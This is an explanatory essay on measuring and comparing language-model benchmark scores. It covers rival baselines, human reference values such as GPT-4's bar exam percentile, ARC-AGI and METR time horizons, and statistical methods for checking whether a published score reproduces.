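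Rerunning the models puts them all under the same conditions, but the team that does it has spent much longer on its own model than on its rivals, and it benefits if the rivals do badly. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) lists rescoring competitors as a pitfall, along with choosing convenient competitors and benchmarks. It cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than standard numerical methods. Sixty of the papers had underreported how well the standard methods do.

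A team can unintentionally put rival models at a disadvantage. Chang and colleagues tested most of Rufus-Air's agent skills in the same harness they had used to train those skills. On Tau2-Bench's telecom tasks, Rufus-Air scored 93.0 and GLM-4.5-Air scored 32.7. Both models were tested under the same conditions, but only Rufus-Air had been trained in them, so some of the gap may reflect its familiarity with the harness.

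In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The papers claimed to improve reasoning, in some cases with random rewards or with the model's own confidence as the reward. Chandak and colleagues concluded that the size of the improvement was unclear for most of the seven. The papers' baseline scores, for the models before this training, were well below those Qwen, the developer, had published. In several cases, the trained model did worse than a properly measured baseline.

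A low baseline can produce a false gain. Suppose a model can solve 65 of 100 problems but writes 15 of the answers in a form that the scoring code can't read, so it scores 50. Training teaches it the expected form and how to solve three more problems, raising its score to 68. The paper reports a gain of 18 points, but a better prompt or better scoring code could have produced 15 of them without the training. If much of a gain comes from formatting, it is also less surprising that training could seem to work with rewards unrelated to the right answers.

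In these papers, copying the developer's score would have given a more demanding baseline than rerunning did, but the published score isn't always the right one to use. If Qwen's figure came from prompts with worked examples, the trained model should get the same examples. A paper that claims only to improve results with one prompt can use the untrained model's score with that prompt, but a claim to improve reasoning needs the best score the untrained model can reach without further training.

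Hochlehnert and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of both approaches. They reran all the models on the same hardware and software but tuned settings such as temperature separately, with equal effort for each model. Prabhu is an author of both studies, so they are not fully independent.

Some of the published gains disappeared in the rerun. The Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests. In the rerun, the three Open-RS models scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 per cent on AIME 2024, against 28.7 for the model they were trained from. Each model's scores typically varied by five to eight points from run to run, so these differences are not significant. DeepScaleR, trained from the same model, scored 37.0 and also did better on AIME 2025.

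Other gains held up. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3 per cent before reinforcement learning, and three versions trained by different teams scored between 76.5 and 79.4 per cent. But Qwen's own instruction-trained version scored 82.9 per cent, so a paper that left it out would make the new methods look more impressive than they are.

A team can print both the developer's score for a rival model and the score from its own rerun. If the two are close, readers can be somewhat more confident that the team ran the rival properly. If the rerun score is much lower, the team should explain the difference before claiming an improvement. The main table in *Rufus-Air* gives only the team's own measurements for the three rivals it reran, so readers can't make that check there. An outside evaluator has less reason to favour either side but still needs to know which settings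 suit each model. Only eight of the 40 reports in Türkoğlu's survey include any third-party evaluation.

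## Human scores as reference values

The ceiling for a benchmark is often a human score instead of 100 per cent. For BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that tests grammar, *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) gives 81.5 per cent for GPT-2 and an estimated 88.6 per cent for an individual person. Since guessing would score 50 per cent, GPT-2 is 63 per cent of the way from chance to a perfect score, but 82 per cent of the way from chance to the human score. The human score is estimated from a sample of people and could change with the people or the conditions.

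The people tested and their working conditions vary widely between studies. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tested 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers, who had up to five hours and could use calculators but not AI. *MANBench* (2025) recruited 575 people, mostly through social media, and paid each $2 for a survey of about 20 minutes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) paid 424 online fact checkers £15 an hour and let them use the internet and AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. The fact checkers' scores are a poor guide to what people can do unaided, but could be the right reference value for a company deciding whether to replace such workers with a model.

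Human and model scores can also come from different items. *RAIL* (2026), a test of how well models understand audio, has about 6,000 items, too many for one person to answer. *RAIL* drew 640 of them, gave each of 24 people 100 of the 640, and recomputed the models' scores on all 640.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored in about the top 10 per cent on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) also put the score in the 90th percentile. GPT-4's reported score was 298 out of 400, with 158 out of 200 on the multiple-choice questions and 140 out of 200 on the essays.

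Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find the source of the percentile. OpenAI had cited none, and the exam's organisers don't publish percentiles. The researchers who ran the test had mentioned in a footnote a chart from "a recent exam administration". A chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois fits the claim because it places a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

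GPT-4's percentile falls as the comparison group becomes stronger:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are Martínez's own estimates. They assume that first-timers' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 287.6, based on official data, and a spread inferred from New York's pass rate. On this curve, 62 per cent of first-timers score below 298 and 31 per cent score below 270, the most common pass mark. The percentile among those who pass is therefore

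(0.62 − 0.31) ÷ (1 − 0.31) = 0.45

The paper's abstract instead gives the 48th percentile, which its table lists for a score of 300. The 15th percentile for essays is a rougher estimate because Martínez removed everyone with an essay score below 135, even though some of them would have passed with good multiple-choice scores.

Whether GPT-4 passed depends on its score and the pass mark, not on these percentiles, which vary with who else took the exam. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* notes that even Arizona's high pass mark was only 273.

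The score also needs checking, because it depends on the prompt. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice section and got 75.6 per cent accuracy, against 75.7 in the original study. Accuracy fell to 70.9 per cent with a bare prompt and rose to 79.5 when the prompt included worked examples. These last two accuracies correspond to about 150 and 164 points, or the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time test-takers.

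The essay score is less secure. The graders were lawyers, but they reported no training in marking bar exams and no official marking guide. They compared GPT-4's answers with good sample answers from Maryland. Independent lawyers who marked blinded samples gave scores at least as high, but they probably lacked training and an official guide too. If the true essay score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would still have passed, but its essays would have dropped from the 42nd percentile of first-time test-takers to the 24th.

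The original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez recommends comparing GPT-4 with first-time test takers, or with people who passed to see how it compares with actual lawyers. The 90th percentile is roughly right for the February group, but it was misleading because OpenAI described that group simply as "test takers".

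### Nested sentences

The bar exam dispute was mainly about the comparison group. A grammar test shows how much the instructions can matter. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, gave GPT-2 models sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red". The verb "holds" has to agree with "man", which stands between two plural nouns. The models preferred the wrong form, "hold", more than half the time in such sentences. Without a phrase like "near the cabinets", they made almost no errors on the inner verb.

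An earlier experiment found that people did better than chance on such sentences, but the sentences were in Italian, and the GPT-2 models process English.

Lampinen noticed another mismatch in a 2022 comparison by Lakretz and colleagues. As Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, explain, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw the sentences with no preparation. Lampinen therefore put a few worked examples in the models' prompts. The models then did as well as the people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen. (For those deeper sentences there is no human score, so the models can only be said to match what people achieved on easier ones.)

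The re-test undermines the conclusion that language models can't handle nested grammar, though it doesn't make the earlier scores wrong, since those models were tested without preparation. A few examples in a prompt are not the same as a training session, but a test-taker can learn what the task is from either.

### When identical conditions are unfair

People and models can be tested under almost identical conditions. *GAIN* (2026) tests whether models follow a rule, break it or refer the decision to someone else. Seven people judged each of its 1,200 scenarios, using the same instructions as the models. The only difference was that people clicked a button and models wrote their answer in a structured format.

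Millière and Rathkopf argue that testing people and models under identical conditions is not always fair. In one of their examples, a letter puzzle uses a shuffled alphabet. People can keep looking back at the alphabet, but a model may have to count positions in it, which language models did poorly without a tool. A model that understood the analogy could therefore still answer wrongly because it miscounted. Similarly, someone who can't solve a sum mentally may solve it with pen and paper, and a model may need to write out intermediate steps. Millière and Rathkopf therefore want the incidental demands of a test to be similar for people and models, even if the procedure has to differ.

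Comparisons between model and human scores can be harder to interpret when the result depends on how the model is tested. Millière describes a study by Dentella and colleagues, who asked versions of GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatical. The models did poorly and tended to say yes, unlike people. Hu and colleagues then paired each sentence with a near-identical one that differed in grammaticality, and checked which of the two a model considered more probable. Models were almost always right on most types of sentence, but not on deeply nested ones, where people are also close to chance.

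Dentella, Leivada and their colleagues object that nobody can measure the same probabilities in people, and that people judge whether a single sentence is correct, not which of two is better. Millière replies that the probabilities still show whether a model is sensitive to a grammatical rule. His reply seems right, but it supports a narrower claim than "human-level grammar judgements". Choosing between two sentences is a different task from judging one, so the two scores estimate different quantities.

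Allowing different conditions also gives researchers more freedom to get the result they want. They could revise a prompt until the model succeeds, while giving people one set of instructions and one attempt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against reading human-like abilities into a model's output too readily, and against dismissing an ability because the model shows it in an unfamiliar way. Researchers can limit this freedom by deciding in advance what help the model and the human participants will get, and by reporting the model's score with and without that help. Help that explains the task is easier to justify than help that solves part of it.

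### Human results in ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks intended to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The initial human scores for the first version's private tasks, 97 and 98 per cent, came from two people. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) cites a later study with 316 participants, but they worked on the public evaluation tasks, which are generally easier than the private ones.

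Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested 407 people in person for the second version. Participants completed a short tutorial on the interface and earned 115 to 150 dollars for a 90-minute session, plus 5 dollars for each task they solved. The results include four different human figures:

| Human result | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Share of the final tasks that at least two people solved |
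| 75% | Share of attempts that succeeded, aggregated by task |
| 66% | Share of attempted test grids that people solved, pooled over all attempts |
| 62% | Share solved when the count includes grids that were tested but left out of the benchmark |

A model that scores 70 per cent could be above or below "human level", depending on which human score is the reference. The human score of 100 per cent results from how the tasks were selected, because Chollet and colleagues left out tasks that fewer than two people could solve.

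For the third version, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, replaced the grid puzzles with small games that have no instructions. Players must discover both the rules and the aim. The Foundation recruited 486 members of the public, had ten people try each game, and considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level. Suppose that each person has a 30 per cent chance of completing a certain game. The chance that at least two out of ten will complete it is

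1 − 0.7¹⁰ − (10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹) = 0.85

So a game that 70 per cent of people fail would usually qualify, and it would still be true that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. (Many of the real games had six or more solvers.)

The Foundation contrasts this 100 per cent with scores below 1 per cent for the leading AI systems of March 2026. Later systems have scored far higher, but the two numbers were never on the same scale. The human figure counts games that someone could finish, while a model's score also depends on how few actions it takes:

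level score = (human baseline actions ÷ model's actions)²

The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who failed. The scoring formula limits the credit for beating the baseline and gives later levels more weight.

Many participants would score well below 100 per cent by this method. Someone who finishes only the first three of five levels can get at most 40 per cent. Someone who finishes all five but takes 1.5 times the baseline number of actions on each gets 44 per cent. The average score of all ten people on each game would be a better reference value for a model's score.

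The conditions also differed. People had up to 30 minutes per game, while models could take at most five times the human median number of actions on each level. The Foundation excluded people who rushed through games with little effort, which probably raised the human results. The setup gave neither people nor models much reason to use fewer actions, since people earned a flat 5 dollars for each game they solved and the models were prompted only to win.

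### Human time in METR's tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half its attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is normally the geometric mean of the times of people who succeeded. If one person succeeded in four hours and another in nine, the length would be √(4 × 9), or six hours.

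METR generally gives people the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and asks them to work as quickly as possible. It thinks its times probably overestimate how long experts would take, because the participants know less about the work than a professional who does it every day.

Most of the longest tasks have only estimated human times. METR (2026) reported in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 6 of 14 in the previous version of the test. The measured share fell from 43 to 16 per cent as METR added long tasks to keep up with stronger models.

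The estimates matter most for the strongest models, whose horizons depend on the long tasks. If the real times were half as long as the estimates, a horizon that depended mainly on those tasks would also be about half as long. METR's January results gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. That interval comes from resampling tasks and attempts, so it doesn't account for systematic error in the estimated times.

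People's success rates are another possible reference value. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* says METR gives them little weight because participants had too little incentive to finish long tasks. The post uses them anyway, defining a model's horizon as the task length at which its success rate crosses the human one. The result is very sensitive to the human data. The post's alternative title gives Claude a horizon of 444 billion minutes, but Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be only 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks. The post argues that the projected date for reaching human level would move much less, from early to late 2026.

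### What a human baseline should report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological capabilities. Its requirements for human baselines would be useful in other fields too:

- the number of participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them
- the human results, with a reason if the summary statistic is neither the mean nor the one used for the model
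- any differences between the human test and the AI test
- the testing conditions, including the resources participants could use

If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible, and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement.

OpenAI did not identify the comparison group for GPT-4's percentile, so the figure would not have met these requirements. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures how long a task models can complete without writing out their reasoning, reports 733 human attempts and 495 successes. It does not give the number of participants, because its two sets of records have no common identifier for each person. *ARC-AGI-3* gives details of recruitment, pay and time limits, but readers still can't compare its headline human result directly with a model's score.

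There is less evidence about how often researchers meet such requirements. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 32.4 per cent included a comparison with a human baseline. That figure does not show how many of the baselines were well documented. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three AI developers' reports against all of STREAM. Many of the recommended details appeared inconsistently across the reports, and a few appeared in none.

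Bean and colleagues also found that only 16.0 per cent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This omission is serious when the human group is small. If 12 people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the 95 per cent interval for their average is about plus or minus 10 points, so a model that scores five points higher has not clearly outperformed them.

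## How to re-measure a published value and read the result

Suppose that a paper reports an accuracy of 0.78 for model A, and a team that has built model B measures 0.82 and claims to have done better. The team can check the claim in six steps:

1. Write down the claim and the largest error in A's score that would not affect it. If B leads by 0.04, an error of 0.02 would still leave B ahead, so 0.02 is a reasonable tolerance.
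2. Find the original test items, code, model version and settings.
3. Repeat the measurement of A under the original conditions.
4. Change one condition at a time, such as the prompt, until A's setup is the same as B's.
5. Run both models on the matched distribution with the matched setup.
6. Report A's published and re-measured scores in separate columns, with confidence intervals.

The tolerance is set first because a team that has seen the results can choose one that gives the conclusion it wants. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None of them stated a tolerance in advance. Singh made a related mistake by treating the largest difference observed in each source as that source's tolerance. By that standard, four claims rested on too few test items. Singh later withdrew these tolerances and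 applied one of two percentage points to every claim, which left only one claim with too few items.

### Repeating the original measurement

Finding the original settings can be difficult. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe their evaluations. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older, static benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight fully specified a runnable copy of its software environment. Two teams that get different scores for the same model may therefore be unable to find out why.

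If the model's original answers are still available, the team can score them again before running anything new. Berriche and colleagues point out that re-scoring stored answers by the same rules always gives the same result, whereas generating new answers may not. They also record when they ran each hosted model, because a company can change a model without changing its name. Re-scoring isolates the effect of the scoring rule, which can be large. When Singh changed only how the software extracted answers from the same outputs, one model's GSM8K accuracy rose from 0.232 to 0.566.

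Changing one condition at a time shows which conditions matter. If A scores 0.78 originally, 0.77 with B's scoring rule, and 0.74 with both B's scoring rule and B's prompt, the prompt accounts for most of the drop. The order of the changes can affect this breakdown. For example, a higher limit on answer length might raise the score only with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning.

The re-measured column should contain only new measurements. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, traces every number an agent reports to the run that produced it. An agent scores zero if it copied a number from the paper or hard-coded it. People who re-measure values could use the same check.

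Repeating a measurement once may not be enough to check a published score. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran an unchanged configuration 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks for agents that use tools. The scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The agent behaved differently from run to run, and the language model that judged it wrote new criteria each time.

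More repeats make the new average more precise but don't reduce the noise in the published score. If a published LiveMCPBench score came from a single run, run-to-run variation alone would give it a 95 per cent interval of about ±11 points, so even a hundred repeats that averaged four points lower would not show that anything had changed.

### Separate items and paired items

Suppose the team re-measures A and gets 0.74, and that the published and new scores each come from 500 different items. The standard error of the difference is

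√(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 500 + 0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 500) = 0.027

The 95 per cent interval is the difference of 0.04 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −0.01 to 0.09. A's accuracy might have dropped by nine points or not at all, so we can't conclude from this result that it dropped.

If both scores come from the same 500 items, much of the noise cancels, because an unusually hard item lowers both. The uncertainty then depends on how many items changed. Say that A got 30 items right the first time and wrong the second, and 10 the other way round. The difference is still (30 − 10) ÷ 500 = 0.04, but its standard error is

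√((30 + 10) ÷ 500 − 0.04²) ÷ √500 = 0.0125

The interval is now about 0.015 to 0.065, which excludes zero. The accuracies are the same as before, but the interval is less than half as wide.

This calculation needs a record of which items A got right each time. A's totals of 390 and then 370 right are consistent with anywhere from 20 to 240 items switching between right and wrong. The interval would be about 0.02 to 0.06 with 20 switches and about −0.02 to 0.10 with 240.

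The records also have to identify the items. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept the result for every problem under each condition but did not link the results across conditions, so one of its comparisons rests on averages from three runs when a paired test could have used 5,000 problems. None of the 16 claims Singh examined came with item-level results for the tasks behind it. On a public leaderboard, Singh found pairs of runs that had no items in common, which nobody could have noticed from the totals.

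Item-level results can also reveal changes that don't show in the totals. Singh collected 1,707 public comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different items right. In the most extreme case, 34 of the 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right. If a repeat measurement that was meant to be exact gives the same total but many different answers, either the model's answers are partly random or some setting has changed.

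### Testing for agreement

Failing to find a statistically significant difference between two scores does not show that they agree. With only 50 separate items per test, accuracies of 0.78 and 0.62 give a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −0.02 to 0.34. The difference is not statistically significant, but it would be wrong to say that 0.78 had been reproduced.

The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the true difference is at least as large as the tolerance, in either direction. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the tolerance and one to rule out a difference below minus the tolerance. With a 5 per cent error rate for each test, the scores count as equivalent if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the tolerance and plus the tolerance.

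For the 500 paired items, the 90 per cent interval is 0.04 ± 1.645 × 0.0125, or 0.019 to 0.061. The conclusion depends on the tolerance:

| Tolerance | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | The scores differ by more than the tolerance |
| 0.02 | Undecided |
| 0.05 | Undecided |
| 0.07 | The scores are equivalent |

With the planned tolerance of 0.02, the team can say that A's accuracy fell, but not quite that it fell by more than the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.07, the scores would count as equivalent even though the 95 per cent interval excludes zero, because a real difference can be too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, reports four models whose scores in the two languages differed significantly in paired tests, but by no more than 4.8 points, which was within its tolerance of 10. That tolerance would be too wide for comparing A with B, where the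 claimed lead is four points.

Readers may disagree about the tolerance, so it helps to report the smallest one at which the scores would pass as equivalent, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For the paired example, it is about 0.061. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports the smallest passing tolerance alongside the five-point tolerance it set in advance. Its system passed as equivalent to GPT-5.2 but not to Claude Opus 4.6, where passing would have required a tolerance of seven points.

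Singh gives a formula for planning how many paired items a test needs:

items needed = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d ÷ m)²

Here d is the share of items whose result changes and m is the tolerance. The formula gives the number of items needed for an 80 per cent chance of establishing equivalence if there is no true difference. With d = 0.08, as in the example, and a tolerance of 0.02, the team would need about 1,240 items. If each test used separate items, it would need about 5,640 per test. Halving the tolerance quadruples these numbers, and any true difference also raises them.

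Two scores can be close without meeting this standard. Singh compared two compressed versions of the model Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 arithmetic problems, and their scores differed by only 0.58 points. But the versions disagreed on 17.7 per cent of the problems, so establishing equivalence within two points would take 2,730 problems.

### Four outcomes

The team now has to decide whether A's published value reproduces and whether B still leads under matched conditions. The first three rows of the table below apply when there are enough items for clear conclusions, and the last applies when there are 50 items.

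| Outcome | A, original conditions | A, matched conditions | B, matched conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value reproduces and the comparison holds | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| The value reproduces but the comparison fails | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| The value does not reproduce | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| The data cannot decide | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 0.78 ± 0.11 | 0.82 ± 0.11 |

If the team reproduces the value and the comparison holds, it can use 0.78 as a reference value and say that B is more accurate than A on this distribution with this setup. Other tasks would need their own tests.

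If the team reproduces the published value but B no longer leads under matched conditions, the team should withdraw its claim about B, because the apparent lead came from the difference in conditions. The published 0.78 is still valid for the original test.

If the value doesn't reproduce, 0.78 can't serve as a reference value until someone explains the gap. The failure alone doesn't show which measurement is wrong. B's lead in the matched test doesn't depend on the published value, so it could still be real. But the team may have set A up badly, which would explain the low score and make the matched comparison unfair too.

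If there is too little data to tell whether the published and re-measured scores differ, the team should say so and state how many items would be enough. It should not report that it found no difference, because many readers would take that to mean the scores agree.

### A failed reproduction and a withdrawn conclusion

Noël, whose work on where to ablate sparse-autoencoder latents came up earlier, reports one failed reproduction and one conclusion that did not survive matching.

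The failed reproduction concerns Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, who studied latents that respond mainly to one word. Their detector examines the 20 strongest activations of each latent and applies three criteria:

- The strongest activation must exceed the next by at least 30 per cent of its own value.
- At least 60 per cent of the 20 must come from the same word, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
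- The word must be complete, not a fragment.

Noël ran his own version of this detector at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found 0.41 to 0.44 times the reported share of such latents. He has no explanation for the difference and does not state which published figure he used. Cho and colleagues report 0.47 per cent for Gemma-2-2B as a whole and 0.92 to 0.99 per cent for several types of SAE at layer 12. If he used the layer 12 figures, his result was about 0.4 per cent.

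One possible cause is the amount of text, since Noël seems to have used about four times as much as Cho and colleagues. With more text, the second-strongest activation is more likely to come close to the strongest, so fewer latents may meet the first criterion. Running the detector on the original amount of text would test this.

The published percentages also need checking. For GPT-2 small, Cho and colleagues count the latents in all 12 layers but divide by the number of latents in one layer. If they did the same for Gemma-2-2B, its overall percentage couldn't be lower than the percentage for any single layer. But they report 0.47 per cent overall and 0.50 per cent for the first layer, so they may have used more than one denominator.

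Until someone resolves this, the reported share is not a safe reference value. Noël criticizes only the detector. He found no grounds to dispute the paper's main correlation, that ablating these latents does more direct damage in later layers.

Noël withdrew his earlier claim that causal importance is not a property of a latent. He had based it on measurements at each dictionary's own tokens, and only 49 of 5,436 combinations of latent and token were common to all six dictionaries. Because the data could not separate the effect of the token from that of the dictionary, he had to measure again at shared tokens.

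Most of the apparent disagreement between dictionaries disappeared once the tokens matched, so the original comparison between them did not hold. The original numbers were still roughly reproducible. When he retrained the dictionaries, the shares of variance in his analysis were within 1.8 percentage points of their earlier values.

Noël withdrew five claims during the project. The proposed mechanisms that held up on 96 sequences of text but later failed all failed at 384 sequences, even though each had been statistically significant. He also found a fault in the matching. After he corrected the code that samples latents, the analysis kept reading the old files and compared two sets of 240 latents that had only seven in common. His software now blocks comparisons between sets that share less than 80 per cent of their latents.

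### How an audit can go wrong

Errors like these can make an audit's conclusion false without showing in its reported numbers. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded the faults in their own audit of five safety benchmarks, which used two language models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They edited 200 items from each benchmark. Some edits changed only the format or wording, while others changed what the benchmark is meant to measure, for example by making a toxic sentence harmless. They divided the effect of the meaningful edits by the effect of the superficial ones. A high ratio suggests that the benchmark responds to what it is meant to measure.

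They sort the faults into five failure modes, one of which, unfaithful scoring, occurred in three forms:

| Failure mode | What happened | What an auditor could have concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Edits with no effect | Format edits to two benchmarks never reached the prompt that the scorer used | Formatting does not affect the scores |
| Faulty answer extraction | The software could read only 44% of Qwen's answers on TruthfulQA and marked the rest wrong | The model is inaccurate and sensitive to formatting |
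| Unfaithful scoring | On CrowS-Pairs, the software counted the stereotyped sentence as the right answer, and Mistral scored 0.99 | The model is almost free of bias |
| Unfaithful scoring | On TruthfulQA, the right answers always came first, and Qwen scored 1.000 | The model is perfectly truthful |
| Unfaithful scoring | On ToxiGen, the scorer saw only the 50 most probable tokens, which usually included neither possible answer | Only toxicity affects the score |
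| Broken pairing | The code resampled original and edited items separately, giving an interval 26.4 wide around a ratio of about 9.5 | The results are too noisy to use |
| Misread purpose | On BBQ, Qwen's answers stayed the same when the demographic group changed, so the ratio was 0 | The benchmark is broken |

The last conclusion is wrong because BBQ tests for social bias, and a fair model should give the same answer whichever group the question mentions. But Qwen's accuracy on BBQ's three-option questions was 0.34, so it may have been guessing, and the result is weak evidence of fairness too.

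Li and colleagues introduced the ToxiGen fault while repairing the edits that had no effect. Because the scores looked plausible, they found the fault only by inspecting the underlying probabilities. After all the repairs, the verdict changed for seven of the ten model-benchmark pairs.

None of the ten final results could be confirmed, because confirmation requires six checks and two of them were still only proposals. The best results were for TruthfulQA, but they may contain another fault. The average effect of the meaningful edits there is exactly 1.000 for both models, which means that every right answer became wrong and every wrong answer became right. Swapping the labels for right and wrong would produce this pattern whatever the models answered, and an earlier version of the code did swap them. Li and colleagues say they replaced that step, but a result this perfect should be checked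 again.

The study covers only two models and one prompt template, and its list of failure modes is not meant to be complete. The evidence for broken pairing is the weakest because it comes from a third model that Li and colleagues had dropped, and there is no comparison of results before and after the repair. Still, each fault is easy to make, and a reader could not have detected it from the final scores. Li and colleagues ask auditors to publish a record of every fault, including the wrong number readers would have seen and how much the repair changed it.

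### When nobody can repeat the measurement

If a company has retired model A, nobody can check whether 0.78 reproduces, and a newer model with the same name is not a substitute. The team may still be able to match the conditions by running B with the original items, prompts and scoring rule, if these are available. If someone also kept A's answers, the team can compare the models item by item; otherwise, with only A's total, it has to use the wider interval for separate items.

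If the original prompt is unpublished, the team can choose several reasonable prompts in advance and report A's score with each. If the scores fall between 0.72 and 0.79, the published 0.78 is plausible but unconfirmed. Scores between 0.60 and 0.68 would suggest that an undisclosed setting strongly affects the result, or that someone made an error. If the team searched for a prompt that gives 0.78 and reported only that one, the same method could make almost any published value look reproducible.

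A value read off a plot has reading error as well as sampling error. If the reading could be wrong by 0.01 in either direction, the interval of −0.01 to 0.09 for separate items widens to about −0.02 to 0.10. A plot of averages also doesn't show item-level results, so a paired comparison is impossible unless the authors supply them.

In each of these cases, the column for the repeat under original conditions should stay empty, with a note explaining why. The published value can remain in its own column as an unverified figure. Five of the 16 claims in Singh's audit gave too little information to assess numerically. Singh calls none of the 16 false, because a compressed model may well be as good as the original even if the published evidence cannot show it.
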